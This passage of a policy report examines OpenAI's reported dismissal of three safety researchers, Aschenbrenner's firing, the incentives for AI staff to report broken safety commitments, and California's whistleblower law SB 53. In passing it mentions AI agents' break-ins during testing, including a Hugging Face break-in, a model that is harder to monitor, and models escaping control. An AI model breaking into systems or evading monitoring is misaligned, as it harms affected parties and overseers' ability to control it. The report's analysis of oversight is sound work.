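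An employee who thought the question too narrow might have been tempted to tell METR more than the company had approved. That would have broken the rules, though with the public interest in mind. Nobody has shown that any of the three did this, and Nolan cautions that whatever they allegedly shared may have had nothing to do with the agents' break-ins.

### From a news article to three phones

On September 1, two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information published an article about a secret technique behind the model. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source, according to Free Press Journal. Later that month its security team called in the three researchers and asked to see the Signal chats on their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt.

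Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in the researchers' chats with Greenblatt. Bloomberg described the information differently, reporting, according to Nolan, that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could be a loose description of the same secret or a different one.

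OpenAI had a good reason to investigate, because a better model design is worth a great deal to a competitor. The design was still secret after OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor, since a company can disclose a technique's side effect without disclosing how the technique works.

The disappearing messages are harder to interpret, because a leaker would use them but careful people also use them out of habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the security team thinks there is a 10% chance that a given researcher leaked, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 45% of innocent researchers also use them, finding them raises the chance to only about 18%. If just 5% do, it rises to about 67%. OpenAI could have found out how common disappearing messages were among its safety staff, but it hasn't published anything about this.

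A company could also forbid disappearing messages for any conversation about work, so that using them would be a violation whatever they contained. There is a sensible case for such a rule, because messages that have disappeared can't be used to prove guilt or innocence. OpenAI's reported statements don't mention such a rule.

Greenblatt had been part of the METR team that worked inside OpenAI, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, so talking to Greenblatt was presumably part of Korbak's job for a time. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, while the Journal wrote about Signal chats with Greenblatt, and these may well be the same conversations. But Greenblatt's work with METR wouldn't have entitled him to hear everything. In the language of government secrets, he had a need to know how the agents had behaved in July, which doesn't obviously extend to the design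 of Astra.

### What each side says

On October 1, OpenAI said the three researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company told the Journal they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling" such information.

The researchers replied on October 8 in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in separate posts on X. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They also gave their own accounts of why they had lost their jobs, as Forlini, ABC News and Free Press Journal reported.

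| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |

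Balesni also wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

OpenAI answered the following morning that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News reported that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but it didn't say what they were or connect them with METR or Hugging Face.

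Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of mishandling information. The account of the phones and the disappearing messages is less certain, since it comes from the Journal's reporting and Constantin repeats it with the word "reportedly". The two sides dispute whether any secret got out. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company and deny being The Information's source. In its reported public statements, OpenAI doesn't accuse them of that leak. If the Journal is right about how the inquiry began, OpenAI was looking for the source of an article but dismissed the three over something else.

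OpenAI could be right even if no secret got out. In one of its first statements, which Forlini quotes, it said the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". That suggests a rule about getting approval first. Balesni says he removed the sensitive details himself, but that wouldn't excuse breaking such a rule, however good his judgment was. He would have a defense if OpenAI normally let its safety staff decide what was fit to share and overruled him afterward, much as Los Alamos declared James Doyle's article classified after clearing it. The company could settle this point by publishing the rule, which is unlikely to be sensitive.

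### Congress asks, and METR's access

Almost as soon as the news broke, Representative Greg Casar of Texas accused OpenAI of firing whistleblowers. On October 29 he and 19 other House Democrats sent the company 11 sets of questions, Constantin reports. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered that grounds for firing. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted a promise that the company wouldn't fire people who share safety information.

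The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it wrote to Casar on August 31. Constantin doesn't name the two employees, so it's unclear whether they were among those dismissed.

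The lawmakers wanted answers by November 13. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any.

In their letter, the researchers raised a more immediate worry, that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI announced neither step when it defended the dismissals. But METR had no right to the access it got in August, for two days and then six. OpenAI had invited it, and two of the people OpenAI later dismissed had worked on that investigation from inside the company.

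### Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He gave the fullest account of his dismissal himself, in a 2024 podcast interview. Zvi summarizes it in *OpenAI #8*, a blog post very sympathetic to Aschenbrenner.

By this account, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI wasn't protecting its model weights and research secrets well enough against spies, particularly China's. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

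A team at OpenAI later went through all of Aschenbrenner's communications. Interviewers asked him about his views on safety and security, about the superalignment team's loyalty to the company, and about what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner had declined to sign a letter in which most employees demanded that the board resign.

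OpenAI's main accusation was that Aschenbrenner had leaked a brainstorming document by sharing it with three outside researchers about six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that the only line the company could cite as confidential was about planning for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, in 2027 or 2028. He says his team had already published a similar timetable. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't remember who had received the document, and it objected to his conversations with outsiders about whether the government would take over the development of advanced AI.

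The dismissal became public when The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK's *OpenAI fires researchers* noted that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

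In July 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they hadn't led to his departure. Zvi had written the month before that he had seen no denial from OpenAI.

Aschenbrenner says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the security memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning." This would be remarkable evidence if someone else could confirm it, because government agencies accused of retaliation usually argue that they would have done the same thing anyway. OpenAI would have admitted that it wouldn't have fired him without the memo, even if the leak was real and a violation.

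Aschenbrenner says he got his earlier warning for taking a security problem to the board, which is one of the most appropriate places in a company to report one. OpenAI may have meant only that he already had a warning on file, since employers often punish a second offense more harshly than a first. But if the first offense was reporting a problem to the board, the harsher punishment was still partly for that report.

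Aschenbrenner wanted more security at OpenAI, so these disputes were not simply between openness and secrecy. OpenAI dismissed him for failing to protect its secrets while he was complaining that the company protected them poorly. They could both be right, since someone can correctly identify security weaknesses and still be careless with a document. But a security team that wanted to learn about weaknesses had good reason to keep hearing his concerns.

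OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner shortly before he would have earned his first shares, which were worth close to a million dollars. It offered him the shares if he signed its exit documents, and he refused. Zvi thinks the timing was deliberate. Whether or not it was, it gave the company leverage over what Aschenbrenner could say afterward.

### Were the reasons pretexts?

A stated reason can be true and still be a pretext. If OpenAI would have overlooked the same messages from an employee who had never objected to anything, the messages don't explain the dismissals. Four kinds of evidence usually help to show whether a reason is a pretext, but the public record contains very little of any of them.

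| Question | 2026 dismissals | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI give its reasons in writing? | Not to Korbak, by his account | Not publicly known |
| Did it treat others who did the same alike? | Not publicly known | He says such sharing was normal; OpenAI dismissed Izmailov too |
| Who decided? | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| How soon after the criticism? | Within weeks | After the memo, but the interval is unclear |

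Written reasons matter because an employer can't easily change them later. In Robert MacQueen's case, the inspector general could compare the Secret Service's written reasons for revoking his clearance with its earlier reason for suspending it. Nobody outside OpenAI can make a similar comparison for its dismissals. OpenAI's public wording changed from mishandled information to a pattern of misconduct and a breach of trust, but these phrases are vague enough that they could all describe the same reason. The phrase "accessing and handling" fits both Wang's account of the email and Korbak's account of METR. OpenAI may have had a different complaint about each of them from the start.

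A company has fair reasons to be vague in public, since describing a leak can spread it and former employees might sue over what the company says about them. But OpenAI could have given each researcher a private letter listing the rules it said they had broken and when. Korbak says the company told him only verbally that he was being dismissed for his communication with METR. Someone given such a general reason has no specific allegations to rebut.

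The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees, as in any search that starts with critics. In the 2026 case, the fair comparison is with staff who knew Astra's design and talked to outside researchers but had never argued for readable reasoning. The three have a weak complaint if OpenAI asked all of those staff to unlock their phones and dismissed everyone it found using disappearing messages with outsiders, and a much stronger one if it asked only the three. The House Democrats asked whether the company had dismissed other people for raising concerns, but they should also have asked whom it had investigated and kept.

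Aschenbrenner says his outside conversations were within OpenAI's norms and that several dozen former colleagues agreed. People who have left a company with a grievance may not be the best judges of its norms, but agreement from that many would still support his account. On the other hand, if Izmailov shared something similar and had never written a memo to the board, his dismissal suggests that OpenAI dismissed people for leaks whether or not they had complained. However, nobody has said publicly what Izmailov shared, so the two cases may not be comparable.

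It would also help to know who made the decisions. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that in August an OpenAI spokesperson identified the head of safety as Saachi Jain. But the head of safety may only have delivered the decision, and the security team ran the investigation. Even an honest investigation wouldn't rule out retaliation if an executive who was tired of the three researchers' objections had given the security team their names.

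The names could also have come up without anyone at OpenAI wanting to get rid of these employees. An investigator looking for the source of the Astra article would naturally start with people who knew about the design, disliked it and talked to outsiders as part of their jobs. Korbak and Balesni fit that description. People on the same side of an argument also tend to talk to each other and to the same outsiders. Both points make it hard to infer much from the fact that all three dismissed employees were on the same side.

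News of the dismissals came 36 days after METR published its report, 30 days after The Information's article and 22 days after Blumenthal cited Korbak. An inspector general reviewing a clearance case would usually accept intervals this short as a sign that a report had contributed to the punishment. The timing is weaker evidence here because the suspected leak happened in the same few weeks as the criticism. A leak investigation that began on September 1 could easily have ended on October 1, whether or not it was honest.

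In Aschenbrenner's case, the order of events matters more than the interval. By his account, OpenAI warned him about the memo, then searched all his communications and found the document it used against him, which was about six months old. If that is accurate, the complaint came before the search and the search produced the charge, as happened to several of the government's critics. His case therefore looks more like retaliation than the 2026 dismissals do, though the evidence for it is almost entirely his own word. For the 2026 dismissals, the most revealing document would probably be the first page of the security team's file, which would show the date, whom the team planned to question and why it chose each person.

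## Whether security measures deter reports of broken safety commitments

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed say the dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). The public may never learn whether OpenAI's stated reasons were pretexts, but the researchers' former colleagues still have to decide whether it's safe to complain. Even if OpenAI didn't intend to discourage them, an honest leak investigation that looks like retaliation can frighten staff as much as actual retaliation.

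### The employee's calculation

Suppose a researcher discovers that her company skipped a test it had publicly promised to run. If she decides purely by weighing the consequences, she will report it when

*p* × *V* > *r* × *C* + *b* × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that her report gets the problem fixed, and *V* is how much she values a fix. *r* is the chance that the company dismisses her in retaliation, and *b* is the chance that it investigates her after the report and dismisses her for an honest breach of a security rule. *C* is how much losing the job would harm her.

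To use invented numbers, suppose she would pay $1 million to have the test done properly, and thinks her report has a 40% chance of achieving this. Reporting is then worth $400,000 to her. She puts the chance of retaliation at 10%. The chance that the company finds a breach it can punish is 2% if it searches only her work accounts and 15% if it also inspects her phone. Dismissal would cost her $500,000 in lost pay and career prospects, or $3 million if she has $2.5 million in unvested shares.

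| Her situation | Chance of dismissal | Expected cost | Does she report? | Chance of success she would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unvested shares, no phone inspection | 12% | $60,000 | Yes | 6% |
| No unvested shares, phone inspection | 25% | $125,000 | Yes | 12.5% |
| Unvested shares, no phone inspection | 12% | $360,000 | Yes | 36% |
| Unvested shares and phone inspection | 25% | $750,000 | No | 75% |

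Either the unvested shares or the phone inspection alone would not stop her from reporting, but the two together would. Phone inspection adds $65,000 to her expected cost if she has no unvested shares and $390,000 if she has them. So a company whose share price rises could hear less from its critics even if its security team changes nothing.

The formula leaves out conscience. Someone who couldn't live with keeping quiet gains something from reporting even if the report fails, and so would report at much lower odds of success than the table suggests.

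### Access, evidence and fear

Frightening employees is only one of several ways security measures can prevent reports. If a company restricts test results to one team, a researcher on another team never learns that anyone skipped a test, so she never has to decide whether to report it. A staff survey wouldn't detect this, because she could truthfully answer that she wasn't withholding any concerns.

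She may also see the breach but be unable to prove it. Suppose she isn't allowed to keep a copy of the results, and this cuts her chance of success from 40% to 10%. Reporting is now worth only $100,000 to her, though she is no more afraid than before. If she has no unvested shares, she still reports when the company doesn't inspect phones, but inspection is now enough to stop her. If she has unvested shares, she stays quiet whether or not the company inspects phones.

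Monitoring can increase the risk of retaliation, even if managers become no more vindictive, by helping them identify who made a report. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) presents a 2010 survey of about 42,000 federal employees. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 43% said they had been identified as the source, and about 36% of that group said they had then suffered reprisal or threats of it. If only identified reporters faced reprisal or threats, about 15% of all reporters did. If monitoring exposed 90% of reporters and managers behaved as before, that share would be about 33%.

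The board also asked all its respondents what would affect their decision if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow.

| Concern | Share who said it would matter to some or a great extent |
|---|---|
| Whether they had enough proof | 74% |
| Nothing would be done to stop it | 54% |
| Suspension, demotion or dismissal | 37% |
| Managers becoming less tolerant of their small mistakes | 35% |

The last of these is close to the researcher's worry about an honest breach, but twice as many people worried about proof as about losing their jobs. Judging by these answers, a company that restricts which employees can see its test results may prevent more reports than one that searches phones.

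Older figures also suggest that employees need to believe a report will achieve something. According to GAO, the board found in 1983 that 69% of federal employees who knew of misconduct hadn't reported it. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that they thought nothing would be done.

### How often reporters are punished

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the most relevant recent study of what happens to people who report. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, the group that supported Franz Gayl. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

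Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of them. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped the careers of 17–30%. The figures are ranges because the sources were sometimes unclear. For example, the lower figure for retaliation includes none of the unclear cases, and the higher one includes all of them.

These rates are probably too high for ordinary employees. Retaliation makes a better story, so whistleblowers who were punished are more likely to become famous, and a group that defends whistleblowers will know of more of those who were punished. The sample is also small. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. In the federal survey, whose sample was much larger and less famous, the rate was about a third among people whose identity was known. But the survey measures what employees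 perceived, and some may have blamed their report for a bad appraisal they would have received anyway.

Beri and Baker also looked for what had discouraged these people before they reported. Fear of retaliation was present in 43–83% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act in 40–83%. All 30 reported anyway, so the study can't show how many others stayed silent because of the same fears. The researchers acknowledge this and tried to compensate by gathering information about colleagues who knew and said nothing.

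Fear of retaliation appears to be widespread among federal employees. The nonprofit Partnership for Public Service surveyed 11,083 of them in November and December 2025, after the government had canceled its own annual survey. Only 22.5% were confident that they could report a suspected violation without retribution. The group warns against comparing its results with the government's earlier ones, so this figure doesn't prove that confidence has fallen. The Merit Systems Protection Board asked inspectors general what they would tell someone they cared about who was thinking of reporting to an inspector general. Many said they would encourage it, but most added a warning about the possible consequences.

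### What people say they would do

Most research on whistleblowing asks people to imagine a situation, because employees who have reported something are hard to find. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. In these samples, the characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported. Asking staff if they would report a broken promise may therefore tell an employer little about how they will act.

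Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, compared actual and hypothetical reporting in a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime at their current company, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the others whether they would report such a crime. Moving from the least fear to the most was associated with a drop of about 32 percentage points in actual reporting. In the hypothetical cases, the same increase in fear was associated with a drop in people's stated likelihood of reporting of only about 8% of the scale.

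If people underestimate fear when they imagine reporting, the federal employees who ranked proof above punishment may have done so too. But Oelrich's result is too weak to reverse that ranking. In a stricter test limited to people who were sure of their hypothetical answer, the difference between −0.40 and −0.35 was no longer statistically significant. His measure of fear also combined worry about consequences at work with doubts that the company would investigate properly or keep the reporter's name confidential, so part of the effect may come from a belief that reporting is futile. Employees who kept quiet may also remember being more afraid than they were, because fear excuses their silence better than indifference does.

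Some researchers doubt that fear has a consistent effect. *Intention to whistleblow* notes that in numerous studies, expecting retaliation didn't necessarily make people less willing to report. The effect may depend, for example, on how supportive their colleagues are or how competent they feel to make a report. This is reasonable, but the studies were again mostly based on asking people what they intend to do.

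There is better evidence that surveillance changes behavior, though it doesn't come from workplaces. *Chilling Effects* (Penney 2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks made the NSA's monitoring of the internet front-page news. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and hardly anyone gets into trouble for it, so people may avoid harmless behavior because someone might be watching. A researcher who suspects that a test was skipped might likewise stop opening old test reports, or stop asking an outside friend how such tests normally work. But a researcher who has found a serious danger has a much stronger reason to take the risk than someone who wants to read a Wikipedia article.

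### What AI staff report

There is much less evidence about AI companies. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a study in which 82% of AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked on a leading model. Keeping quiet in a meeting is also very different from concealing a broken commitment, since someone who says nothing in front of colleagues might still write to a manager afterward. Changing security policy would not remove these workers' fear for their reputations.

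*Call on AI companies*, an appeal for published whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff at leading AI companies. Many interviewees didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and another felt uncomfortable asking how the procedure worked. People who agree to talk to campaigners probably trust their employers less than average. But the expectation of subtle consequences still matters for the model, because a stalled promotion is far more likely than dismissal and much harder to prove.

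Google DeepMind staff in London have complained about legally binding limits on what they can say about AI, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Their complaints suggest that they are more frustrated than terrified, though they could still be obeying the limits.

AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect people who raise concerns about AI, has designed a survey with Coventry University of staff at six leading companies about what keeps them from speaking up. The survey collects no IP addresses, every question is optional, and respondents are told not to use a work device. Precautions like these, which make frightened employees comfortable enough to answer any survey, also make it harder to confirm that respondents work where they say they do. AIWI therefore plans to look for inconsistent answers and include questions that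 only insiders would recognize.

None of this research isolates the effect of security measures on reporting. Researchers would have to compare reporting before and after a company began inspecting phones, or between teams with different access rules, and also know how many breaches there were to report. It's reasonable to believe that harsh security deters some reports, but nobody can say how many without such a study.

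Employees may also be afraid for reasons unrelated to security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. If her colleagues concluded that objecting was dangerous, ending phone inspections wouldn't reassure them.

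### People who speak up anyway

Some people risk large losses to speak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because the risks they feared weren't illegal.

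We know about Kokotajlo because he refused to sign. Someone who signed a promise like that and kept it would leave no public trace, so famous refusals can't show how often such pressure works. AIWI's review of six named whistleblowers in AI and technology has the same limitation. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case the company changed something, but people whose reports changed nothing are less likely to become well known.

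The best-known recent example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that his first shares would have vested two months later. By resigning he gave up those shares, a loss that the researcher in the table only risks, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

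Several current Anthropic employees then publicly agreed with Coxon under their own names. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes two of them, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both wrote that AI could wipe out humanity. This is evidence that not everyone at an AI company is too frightened to say anything alarming.

It is much weaker evidence that they would report a broken safety commitment. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners", and he could explain that fear without a confidential document. As Coxon pointed out, industry leaders have also said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, so an employee who says it isn't contradicting the boss. An employee who reports that the company skipped a particular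 test would probably have to disclose internal information.

The response to Coxon also gives employees mixed evidence about whether reporting works. Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days, and in October he was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on several AI bills. One of them would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But Republican leaders in Congress showed no sign of urgency. An employee who sees that 100 million people read a warning and no federal law followed might reasonably question whether another report would help.

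### Where good security helps reporters

Security and reporting don't always conflict. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore et al., 2016), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, examined whether employers can reduce insider threats by supporting staff as well as monitoring them. It found that organizations whose staff felt more supported tended to have fewer insider incidents. This was a small exploratory survey, and the cause could run the other way, since an employer that has never had a spy has less reason to be strict with its staff. But an employee who thinks managers will listen has less reason to leak a complaint to a reporter.

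The federal survey is consistent with this. Among employees who felt able to report wrongdoing without making their lives harder, the board classed 65% as engaged in their work, compared with 18.5% of those who didn't feel able to. Of the employees whose agencies had taught them their rights, 74% thought the protections against reprisal were adequate, compared with 14% of those who hadn't been taught. Contented employees may give favorable answers to every question, so the training may have had less effect than these figures suggest.

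Formal channels seem to help too. Oelrich counted five measures, including a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training, and each additional measure was associated with an increase of about 15 percentage points in actual reporting. But even if a company sincerely promises not to punish employees for raising concerns, they can't tell from that promise what will happen if the company decides they broke a security rule while raising one. OpenAI (2026) published a policy in January that protects employees' right to raise issues, including about AI safety. Less than nine months later, it dismissed the three researchers, and it says it did so for mishandling information.

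A secure channel could reduce this risk by keeping her name from the people she accuses. In the federal survey, 80% of respondents said that being able to report without revealing their identity would be important. One inspector general told the board that anonymity "makes retaliation nearly impossible", but another said that officials often work out who complained from circumstantial evidence. If only four people knew about the skipped test, removing the researcher's name won't hide her for long. Of the four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it.

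### Agreements between rival labs

Suppose two AI companies promise each other to run certain safety tests before training a larger model. Neither can search the other's computers without seeing its secrets, so each may rely on the other's employees to report a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem for governments and proposes six verification methods, including whistleblower programs. It describes these programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

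Security measures affect both how many people know about a broken safety commitment and how likely they are to report it. Need-to-know rules reduce the number of people who have to know. Vetting may select for loyalty, and unvested shares give even a disloyal employee a reason to act loyally. A security team can make cheating easier to hide even if the company isn't planning to cheat.

Suppose a company believes there is a 20% chance that its rival is breaking the agreement, and then hears no reports. The table shows how likely it should then consider a violation, assuming that employees decide independently whether to report and never make false reports.

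| Employees who would know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report if there is a violation | Chance of a violation after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 98% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 33% | 14% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 4% | 19% |

If 200 insiders would know about a violation and are fairly willing to report it, their silence is excellent evidence that the rival is keeping its word. Silence is much weaker evidence if only a tenth as many people know, or if each is a tenth as likely to report. If both are true, the company learns almost nothing from silence. Even the first case is too optimistic, because employees don't decide independently. They have all watched the same colleague lose her job, and that one dismissal can silence all 200.

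Counting reports can also be unfair to the more open company. If its staff feel free to complain and its rival's staff don't, it will look worse even if the rival breaks the agreement more often. A company that wanted fewer reports could tighten access and truthfully say it was protecting itself from foreign spies.

If a company's staff regularly report small lapses but never mention the agreement, their silence is stronger evidence that the company is keeping the agreement than if they reported nothing. This partial check would work only if an outsider could see the complaints, and a dishonest company could encourage trivial ones.

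Reports can also come too late. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That would be quick enough for most frauds, but an AI company can train and release several models in a year. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years. A rival that learned of a violation after three years would have lost most of what the agreement was supposed to protect.

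Companies that want stronger evidence could have an outsider look for violations instead of waiting for someone to report them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their own safety rules, partly to reassure competitors. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews. Staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they never raised with management, though Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may also censor themselves.

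If a reviewer interviews all 20 people who would know about a violation, the company can't tell from the list of interviews who disclosed it. An employee who wants to protect the company has to lie or visibly refuse to answer, whereas without an interview she only had to do nothing.

Reviewers are themselves a security risk. Homewood and colleagues mention an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. A company that has just restricted its most sensitive methods to 20 people will be reluctant to share them with a reviewer, particularly one who reports to a competitor.

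## What protects an AI employee accused of a security breach

An employee in California who reports a broken safety commitment has much better legal protection today than Leopold Aschenbrenner had when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. Her protection depends mainly on whom she tells. Even if she tells the right official, her employer can defeat her claim by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway for mishandling information, so how companies investigate such breaches matters almost as much as the laws.

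### The "Right to Warn" letter

Much of the pressure for new laws came from an open letter that Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 others published in June 2024. VentureBeat printed the text with the signatures. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name.

The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles. The companies would stop using contracts to forbid criticism about risks, and would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They would also let staff raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. The fourth and most controversial principle barred retaliation against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

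OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate and pointed to its anonymous hotline and a new safety committee on its board. It had already said it wouldn't enforce its non-disparagement agreements. These measures partly met the first two principles, though reports to a company hotline don't go to a regulator.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made a more serious objection in posts on X. He argued that releasing confidential information from a leading AI company can be dangerous even when done with good intentions, and that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they personally thought they should. He also warned that product teams would stop including safety staff in sensitive discussions if any of them might go public later.

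The letter does ask employees to try an adequate internal process first if one exists. But it doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, so in practice the employee would decide. She could be sincere and wrong, and nobody can take back a published secret. Achiam's point about trust also applies in reverse, because safety staff who think they could lose their jobs for talking to outsiders may stop asking awkward questions in the meetings they do attend.

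His argument is strong against disclosure to the public but much weaker against disclosure to an official who has to keep secrets. American lawmakers have mostly made the same distinction.

### What California protects

California already had a whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects employees in any industry who tell the government or their managers about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, calls it the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies. The law's main gap is that it doesn't cover reports of serious dangers that aren't illegal.

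SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, reduces that gap by making some safety commitments legally binding. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that breaking the framework therefore violates the law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. The employee doesn't have to show that the broken commitment was dangerous. Employees can also report a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risks, which is a violation too.

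SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger even when the company has broken no rule. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage. The definition is unclear, and could cover everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that the provisions had been "winnowed down".

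The danger must also include a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a human directs therefore doesn't qualify on that ground, however large it is. New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger to a single person.

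Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused. LawAI notes that companies may still try to work out who made an anonymous report. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but a retaliation claim requires "reasonable cause" for her belief, so she has no claim if the company identifies and dismisses her for reporting an honest but poorly supported suspicion.

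If the case reaches court, the statute (text on FindLaw) requires the AI researcher to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her for "legitimate, independent reasons" even without the report. Federal agencies don't have to meet that standard when they defend a clearance decision under the law that followed Directive 19, so on this point she is in a better position than the Navy's sonar engineer.

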